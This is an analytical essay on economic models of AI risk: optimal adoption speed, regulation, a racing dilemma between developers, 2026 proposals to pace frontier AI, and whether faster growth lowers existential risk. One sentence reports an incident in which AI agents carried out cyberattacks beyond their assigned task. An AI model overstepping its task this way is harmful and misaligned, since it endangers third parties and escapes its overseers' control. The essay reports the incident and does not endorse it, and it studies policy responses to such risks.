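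Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has a chance λ of striking in any given year, so this year's risk is μλ. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, which lowers μ. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so μ falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40.

A sector should use the new technology once

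Q_N − Q_O > μλη · [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology, and D is the yearly damage as a multiple of its output. (Acemoglu and Lensman write δ for damage, and they also let the technology suit some sectors better than others.)

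The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector gets stuck, multiplied by the cost of being stuck. That cost includes the output the old technology would have produced, plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g adds up each amount over all future years.

Sectors where misuse would do little damage should switch first. The others follow at an increasing pace as μ falls. If μ drops from 20% to 10%, the planner can accept at least twice as much net damage, and another drop to 5% at least doubles it again. This acceleration depends on the sectors differing in how much damage they could suffer. If they differ instead in how well the technology suits them, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

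In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of sectors:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
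|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The early delay occurs because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that both technologies start out equally good, so the first adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. Learning matters more later. With 2.6% growth, nearly every sector has switched after 43 years, but only about 2% would have if μ had stayed at 20%.

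### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The faster-growing technology gets its first users after about nine years instead of 18. After about 22 years, though, fewer sectors should be using it than would use the slower one. A sector that waits a year loses one year's extra output, but a sector that gets stuck with the technology suffers damage every year, and that damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that grows at 2.6% is worth 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows at 3.8% is worth 500 times.

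If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, a faster-growing technology should be adopted faster. The result in the table also depends on growth being very close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the result reverses, and the faster technology should reach every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman have to keep growth below the discount rate, because total welfare would otherwise be infinite. So their model can't be used to work out how quickly to adopt an AI that raises growth to 10% or 30% a year, unless the discount rate is even higher.

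### A two-year example

A smaller example shows why being unable to stop using a technology matters. Suppose a new technology brings a gain of 10 a year, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 40 a year, for a net loss of 30. The expected gain is 0.8·10 − 0.2·30 = 2 a year. The technology is available for two years, and at the end of the first year everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if no one has used it.

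If people can't withdraw the technology, adopting it now yields an expected 2 a year, or 4 in total. Waiting yields nothing in the first year and an expected 0.8·10 = 8 in the second, when people adopt the technology only if it is harmless. The planner should therefore wait, even though adopting now has a positive expected value.

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it | 4 | 8 |
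| Half chance of being able to withdraw it | 7 | 8 |
| Anyone can withdraw it | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody can withdraw it, and nobody learns the truth | 4 | 2 |

Waiting is better only when people will learn something and may be unable to undo what they have done. Waiting and acting now are equally good when the chance that they can't undo it is one in three.

The example can also reproduce the surprising result about growth. With a 25% chance of getting stuck, adopting now is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 8. Now suppose the technology becomes twice as powerful in the second year, doubling both the gain and the damage. Adopting now is then worth 15 and waiting is worth 16, so the planner should wait. The expected loss from getting stuck has doubled, but the first-year gain that people give up by waiting is still 2. If the gain doubled and the damage didn't, adopting now would again be better, worth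 17 compared with 16 for waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner delays adoption for decades despite having no aversion to risk (a γ of zero). In Jones's stopping model, a planner with the same γ would never stop an AI with a 1% annual risk of extinction. People who disagree about γ could therefore still agree to wait, as long as they expect to learn something useful soon. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion for later work, but it would probably make the planner more cautious.

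### If the first disaster kills everyone

Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at 20% by doubling AI experts' median estimate of existential risk in a survey, which was about 10%, to include lesser misuses. But the disaster in their model is far milder than extinction, because people survive it and half of the sectors that had adopted the technology return to the old one.

In their model, people can recognise the danger even if no sector has adopted the technology. This assumption is reasonable for many kinds of misuse. But if only a real catastrophe could reveal that a superintelligence is dangerous, people would have to run the machine to learn anything. Twenty years without a catastrophe would lower μ from 20% to 8%, but humanity would have a 12.6% chance of dying out during those years, which is most of the risk the planner was trying to avoid.

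Gradual adoption also protects people less when the technology is superintelligence. A society that uses a risky technology in a tenth of its sectors exposes about a tenth of its economy to the damage. But a single superintelligence might be able to kill everyone, whatever it was built to do, so limiting its use to a tenth of sectors could cut the gain by nine-tenths without reducing the danger.

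The case for delay still holds if people can discover the danger without suffering it, for example by testing the system in isolation or by studying weaker systems. The case is then stronger than in the original model, because extinction can't be reversed. It therefore depends mainly on how much people can learn about a superintelligence from weaker systems, which can't be determined from the model.

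### Learning by using the technology

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks people learn about many of AI's harms only by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. If nobody can assess these harms in a laboratory, society learns nothing about them by delaying adoption. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

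Suppose that in the two-year example people can learn whether the technology is harmful only if someone uses it. Waiting is then worth just 2, because people know no more in the second year than in the first. If people can't withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere is worth 4, but a trial in a tenth of the economy is worth 7.6. The trial brings 0.2 in the first year and 8 from adopting a harmless technology in the second, minus 0.6 for the chance that the trial sectors get stuck with a harmful one. That is nearly as good as learning the truth without anyone using the technology. If people can withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere at once is best, at 10 compared with 8.2 for the trial.

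Gans (2024), in the op-ed *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something but add that it might also increase the risk. The two sides disagree mainly about how people discover harm, and both may be right about different harms. Schools can learn from a failed trial of AI tutors, but if a trial of a superintelligence could kill everyone, it would be as dangerous as full adoption, and nobody would survive to learn from that outcome.

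### Firms that don't bear all the damage

A firm keeps the output from a new technology but bears only part of the damage. The rest falls on others and is called an externality. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms use the same rule as the planner, but with their own share of the damage in place of D, so they adopt too early. In the numerical example, a firm bears the square root of the total damage, so it bears half when the total is four times its output. Firms complete adoption of the slower technology after about 30 years instead of the planner's 43, and of the faster one after about 40 years instead of 59.

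The sectors where AI could do the most damage may also adopt it first, because their firms may have little reason to hold back. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy.

One remedy is a tax on using the new technology, equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores. In the slower-growth case, a sector with potential damage of four times its output would first pay a tax of 71% of the output from the new technology. The rate would fall to 30% after 20 years without a disaster and 12% after 40. A government would need a different rate for each sector, because a uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove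 that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms unregulated. Both remedies require the government to know roughly how much harm each use could do.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that when the harm from an algorithm is very uncertain, neither regulatory approval nor liability is enough on its own. If testing is cheap, the best policy combines mandatory beta testing, in which a limited group tries the algorithm first, with liability for the harm it causes. In their model, this combination works even with limited liability, where a developer can lose no more than it owns. In another version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) claimed only that testing and liability together come close to the best outcome.

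Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since changed their recommendation. Their May 2026 version proposes that the regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm immediately and running a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Taxes on harm fail in this version because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what they believe. Developers who are sure that an algorithm is safe won't worry about a tax on damage they don't expect. Liability and taxes on actual damage are useless for extinction because nobody would be left to collect the money, so the regulator has to act beforehand.

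Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined learning by waiting and learning by using in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it is keener to take risks than society is. The best policy, judged by its worst-case result, is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. A firm that likes risk more than society does will stay below the cap only if it has good reason to, and then its caution benefits society as well. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. (In an earlier paper by the same two economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the best policy was a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.)

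Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That judgement looked less secure by September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task.

### The race between developers

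A developer that would like to slow down may fear that a rival won't. Suppose two companies each value survival at 100 and compete for a market worth 40. If they develop AI at the same pace, they share the market equally. If only one races, it takes the whole market. The risk that everyone dies is 2% if both companies hold back, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. The numbers are invented, but they show the problem. Each cell gives the expected payoff to company A, then to company B:

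| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 118, 118 | 90, 126 |
| A races | 126, 90 | 102, 102 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 102 each, although both would prefer the 118 they would each get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable fine of 15 for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. A promise to slow down wouldn't be enough, because each company would gain by breaking it.

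A higher risk of extinction can make each company want to hold back if it is confident that the other will. If the risk is 20% when one company races and 30% when both do, a company that races alone gets 112, less than the 118 it gets when both hold back. But if it expects the other to race, it still does better by racing too, which gets it 84 rather than 80. The companies then mainly need a way to check on each other. Countries face the same choice, except that no government above them can fine them for racing.

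### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter saying that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

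Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes him as saying that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

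Evaluators would let companies check whether their rivals are holding back. That is enough if each company would slow down as long as the others did, but it doesn't help if each gains by racing whatever the others do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, has the same limitation. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it is voluntary. Without penalties, it barely changes what a company gains by racing.

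By the end of November, Amodei was asking for laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they build it. He set out five principles:

- Companies must assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers must examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
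- Evaluators must work inside the companies.
- Developers must wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Regulators can stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

The waiting period resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, especially since the regulator could extend it, as マイナビニュース reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Whether 90 days is long enough depends on what people do in that time. At the rate of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 90 days without incident would lower the estimated chance of disaster only from 20% to 19.8%. If testers had an even chance of finding a dangerous fault in that time, finding none would lower the estimate to 11%.

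Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and began a trial of a 14-day wait during which researchers can use a new model for safety work but not to make its successor more capable. La Nación, in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the postponement. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic released two in November.

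Critics say this isn't enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic makes others race by trying to stay ahead, even while it encourages them to copy its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also gives Anthropic more influence over how others behave. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, from Common Dreams, reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. A new law became more likely after the November elections, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects they could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House.

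Although a US law wouldn't bind China, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. A follower that depends on the leader also gains less by racing alone. In the payoff table, if the lone racer could win only three quarters of the market, its payoff would drop from 126 to 117, slightly less than it would get by holding back too.

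## Whether faster growth lowers total risk: Aschenbrenner and Trammell

People who want to slow AI down assume that slower progress is safer. Economists have used the same observation, that people care more about safety as they get richer, to conclude both that slower progress is safer and that faster progress is.

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, reached the cautious conclusion years before he wrote about AI. He asked how fast an economy should grow when some new technologies save lives, as vaccines do, and others threaten them. The answer depends on whether the value of life rises faster than consumption does. As before, it does when γ is 1 or more, so as people grow richer, additional goods matter less to them relative to the lives that new technologies might endanger. With v at 6 today, a tenfold rise in consumption multiplies the dollar value of a year of life by 14 with log utility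 (γ = 1) and by 115 with γ = 2, but only by about five with γ = 0.5.

In the simplest version, each new technology brings the same chance of killing everyone, as in Russian roulette. Jones's stopping model of AI has the same structure, and in both models the planner eventually stops for good. In a richer version, society also moves money into health care and medical research. Jones found that consumption should sometimes grow much more slowly than it could, or not at all.

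Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, pointed out in a 2020 draft that built on Jones's model that a society that stops inventing still has its nuclear weapons. Even a small annual risk of catastrophe makes catastrophe nearly certain if the risk never ends. He wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." He later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

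### Less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a case that needs no economics. Suppose the annual risk δ depends only on A, the level of technology the world has reached. They call this state risk. Humanity then survives for ever with probability

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt

X is the cumulative risk, the sum of the annual risks over all time. A society that develops twice as fast passes through the same levels of technology but spends half as long at each, so X halves.

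For example, suppose the world faces an annual risk of 0.1% for 50 years, then 0.5% for another 50, and is safe after that. These are the chances that humanity is still alive:

| | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 95% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Double speed | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Technology stops at once | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

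Doubling the speed raises the final chance of survival from 74% to 86%. But the faster society reaches the dangerous stage 25 years sooner, and until year 70 it is more likely than the slower one to have died out. For the first 150 years, stopping at once is safer than doubling the speed. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore accept the whole argument and still want to slow down.

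The gain also depends on reaching a safe stage. If technology stays dangerous forever, X is infinite and humanity eventually goes extinct whether growth is fast or slow. The model so far includes no reason for the danger to end.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer people choose to buy more safety. In their main model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and they actually consume a share x of it:

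C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

People give up the rest of A to reduce the danger by banning risky production methods or paying for things like pandemic detection. α measures how fast technology raises the risk, β how fast sacrifices lower it, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. β has to be larger than α, because otherwise a society couldn't lower the risk even if it froze its consumption and put all its new capacity into safety.

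While people are poor, more consumption is worth more to them than the safety they could buy, so they consume everything and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough to give something up, the best policy keeps the annual risk at

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·V)

where V is the value of humanity's whole future, measured in wellbeing. The numerator is what people gain from a small percentage rise in consumption. With γ above 1, it shrinks as they get richer, while V levels off near a ceiling, so δ has to fall. Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Pollution may follow a similar curve as countries develop.

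A falling risk isn't enough for survival, because it must fall fast enough for the total to be finite. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for illustration (α = 1, β = 2, technology growing at 2% a year and a discount rate of 2%), their formulas give:

| γ | Annual risk in the long run | Consumption growth in the long run | Can humanity survive for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% | 1.0% | No |
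| 1 | Shrinks in proportion to 1/time | 1.0% | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% a year | 0.8% | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | 0.67% | Yes |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | 0.5% | Yes |

With log utility, V keeps growing, but slightly too slowly to bring the risk down in time. The annual risk would be about 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. At that rate of decline, humanity would have only a one in ten chance of surviving from year 100 to year 1,000, and the same chance again from year 1,000 to year 10,000. With γ below 1, faster growth can even shorten humanity's expected lifespan, because it shortens the period in which technology is too primitive to be very dangerous.

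Cheaper safety can't make up for a low γ. However large β is, the long-run risk can't fall faster than γ − 1 times the growth rate of technology, or 1% a year when γ is 1.5. Growth can also be too slow. At that γ, technology that grew in proportion to the fourth power of time would still leave catastrophe certain, and only growth faster than the fifth power would be enough. (The paper prints α − β in this condition, but its own formula for the falling risk implies β − α.)

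The table also shows that Jones and his successors disagree less than they seem to. Technology grows at 2% a year in every row, but once γ is above 1, the planner gives up more than half of that growth for safety. Consumption still grows slowly, as in Jones's model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner want the technology behind it to advance quickly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the change in spending a "pivot to safety" and treats it as a reason to put safety ahead of faster growth, other things being equal.

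According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drove the risk in the 2020 draft, whereas the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their new model meets his objection, since technology now raises the risk directly. That is a fair reply, but they still assume that people can always make technology safe by giving up enough consumption. If nobody knows how to make a technology safe, however much is spent, greater wealth doesn't help.

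### How much does speed help?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ at 1.5. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is roughly the present. They set today's annual risk at 0.1%, a figure often quoted from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change. They value a year of life at four years of consumption. In the simulation, the risk peaks around year 100, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever from today on.

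If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the world would skip ten years of danger. Cumulative risk would fall by 0.011, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because more than 90% of the remaining danger comes after the annual risk peaks, while it declines slowly for centuries.

A lasting change in the growth rate matters far more. Doubling it to 4% would at least halve the cumulative risk, raising the chance of survival from 65% to 81% or more. Halving it to 1% would lower the chance to 42% or less. The effects could be larger than these figures because policy would also change. When people expect faster growth, the future is worth more to them, so they choose policies that sacrifice more now to protect it.

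Nobody has measured most of these inputs, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the graph clear, so the 65% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The planner in the simulation spends nothing on safety until the risk peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and show that spending would begin earlier with a different risk formula.

### When the danger comes from change itself

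Some technologies are dangerous mainly at the moment people try them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. Suppose the future holds ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone. Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after three would raise the chance to 97%.

Hurrying may also make each experiment more dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Trammell model the annual transition risk as proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to the power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, the total risk doesn't depend on speed, as in the ten experiments. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

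Both kinds of risk can be present at once. Suppose progress runs at m times today's speed, and the cumulative risk is 0.20/m from existing technologies and 0.05·m from new ones. Doubling the speed then lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20. If the two numbers are swapped, halving the speed lowers the total to 0.20.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A positive rate can still be lower than today's, as in the second example. The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), read the paper as a rigorous case against pauses and wrote that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The second example doesn't look narrow, because it requires only that new technologies are now more dangerous than existing ones and that haste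 increases the danger.

Under good policy, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2, the limit is 5 when γ is 1.5, but only 2 when γ is 3. Faster progress makes the present more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety, and in this model the same spending protects against every experiment under way. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the advantage of shared protection.

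### Safety that takes time, and policy that fails

The case for speed also fails if safety improves over time regardless of how fast technology grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the annual risk is proportional to the level of technology, A, multiplied by a factor x that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. Suppose the risk starts at 1%. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is 0.02 and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the chance of survival falls to 54% after 1,000 years and eventually approaches zero.

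Bostrom's planner gains from waiting for the same reason. Treaties and inspections may take years to arrange, however rich the world is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a planner chooses the best policy, at least eventually. They argue that slowing down lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. But actual policy seems far from their planner's. They cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That would put β at about 87 instead of 2. With β that high and the annual risk still at 0.1%, the simulated planner would already be making sacrifices for safety. Actual spending aimed specifically at existential risk was around $100 million in 2020, though that figure leaves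 out the costs of regulation.

Countries may also keep taking risks however rich they become. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic of the 2020 draft pointed out that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that the danger from highly capable AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical matters. Growiec and Prettner add that an AI might never make the turn towards safety if its goals were fixed before anyone understood the risk.

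If policy failed completely and x stayed at 1, the risk would rise for ever and catastrophe would be certain however fast the economy grew, though faster growth would bring it sooner.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers the risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they don't present their result as a case against regulation.

### Does it apply to superintelligence?

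Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a sector-neutral acceleration, which brings every technology forward together. It doesn't cover speeding up AI alone. They say that bringing risky technologies forward without the ones that reduce danger doesn't necessarily lower the total risk.

Building superintelligence also looks more like running an experiment than keeping a stockpile. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. If everything depends on one launch, the planner faces the same tradeoff as in Binder's model, where waiting makes the launch safer but prolongs exposure to other threats.

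In the simulation, today's risk is 0.1% a year. At that rate, delaying a superintelligence by ten years adds about a 1% chance of extinction from other causes, even if the superintelligence would have ended all those dangers on arrival. If the launch carries a 10% risk, the delay must reduce it to 9.1% to keep the total risk the same. If the other dangers are 1% a year, the delay must remove nearly the whole 10%. Neither calculation includes the ordinary deaths that Bostrom's planner worries about.

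Wealth may also come too late to make people careful. The planner becomes careful after decades of rising income, but a superintelligence might produce most of its wealth after launch, when people have already taken the risk. A reader in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thread asked why the 2020 graphs covered hundreds of years when people who discuss AI risk usually talk about 20 to 100.

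A commenter in another forum thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the case for speed might fail if the peak of the risk is very high, as it could be with AI. Suppose the dangerous stage in the first table carried a risk of 5% a year instead of 0.5%. Double speed would still be safer than normal speed, with a 28% chance of survival compared with 8%. But a society that stopped before this stage would be safer than either for almost 1,300 years, and could use that time to look for a less dangerous way forward. The model can't represent such a search because it has only one path of technology. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page *Philip Trammell*, his current work includes studying how the speed and order of new technologies affect the risks they pose.

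## How much to spend on reducing the risk: Jones's 2025 estimate

Most of the earlier models are about whether to build a dangerous AI, or how soon. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build it and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. Because the growth comes either way, he now weighs the cost of safety work against the lives it might save, instead of weighing extinction against income.

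In Jones's rough calculation, a VSL of $10 million makes avoiding a 1% chance of death worth $100,000 to an average American. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk, or 5 to 6% of GDP a year for two decades. Like the shares of consumption that Growiec and Prettner calculated, this is the amount worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely, so Jones still has to account for how much each dollar reduces it.

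### The spending rule

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety during one period and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where V is the wellbeing from the rest of that person's own life and β discounts it. Later generations don't count in the main version. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing as it adds by improving the odds of survival. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

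s/(1 − s) = η · δ · Ṽ

η (eta) measures effectiveness. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending goes up by 1%. Ṽ is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, which comes to about 180, or $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000. (His earlier paper put consumption at $40,000.) With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which he treats as low values, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

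### The results

To get a full answer, Jones has to assume how the risk responds to any amount of spending. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes it. In the baseline δ₀ is 1%, the danger arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. He sets α by guessing that one whole year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. As his August 2025 slides put it, a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

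These are some of the results in the March 2025 draft:

| Case | Spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
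| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The curvature of utility, γ, has little effect on this estimate. Jones sets γ at 2, and solving his equation with γ at 1 or 3 changes the baseline only to 18.0% or 14.2%. In his earlier models, the planner had to value enormous future incomes, and that value depended on γ. Here Jones takes the value of life directly from the VSL, and the spending comes out of present income. People who disagree about whether AI is worth a one-in-three risk of extinction could therefore still agree on how much to spend on safety.

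Since nobody knows the other inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from 0 to 100%. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99% of that removable risk. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

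Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones approximates the condition as

ξ · T · WTP < 1

where ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, T is the number of years, and WTP is what removing all of the removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If safety work were five times less effective, or five times less of the risk were removable, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. A very small risk has the same effect. His exact equation puts the limit at a risk of about 0.24%, with the other inputs at their baseline values.

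The recommended budget changes abruptly near these limits. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, his equation gives a budget of zero. If it would remove 20%, the budget is 7.2% of GDP. The budget peaks when this share is a little under one half, then falls because less spending is needed. His baseline guess of one half therefore happens to give almost the largest budget that any guess could.

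### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline fails a simple check because it spends more on reducing the risk than the reduction is worth. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk.

The cause is a mismatch of units. When Jones works out how far the risk falls, he counts ten years of spending. When he works out what the spending costs, u(y − x) counts the lost consumption of a single year against the value of a whole remaining life. Multiplying the cost by ten, so that it covers the same years as the benefit, changes the results completely:

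| Risk with no safety spending | Jones's equation | Cost counted in all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the correction, people should spend nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4%. The figures Jones gives for a 1% risk are correct for a 10% risk. In his main simulation, spending nothing would be optimal in roughly 85% of the runs instead of 33%, and in about half even with risks of up to 10%. The August slides still show the original simulation results, and the abstract of the published chapter still concludes that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

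A 5% risk is the median answer to one version of the question in a large survey of AI researchers, so it isn't an extreme assumption. A reader who accepts that figure can still justify spending 8% of GDP. But the model, with its baseline inputs, doesn't support the claim that even a 1% risk justifies spending that much.

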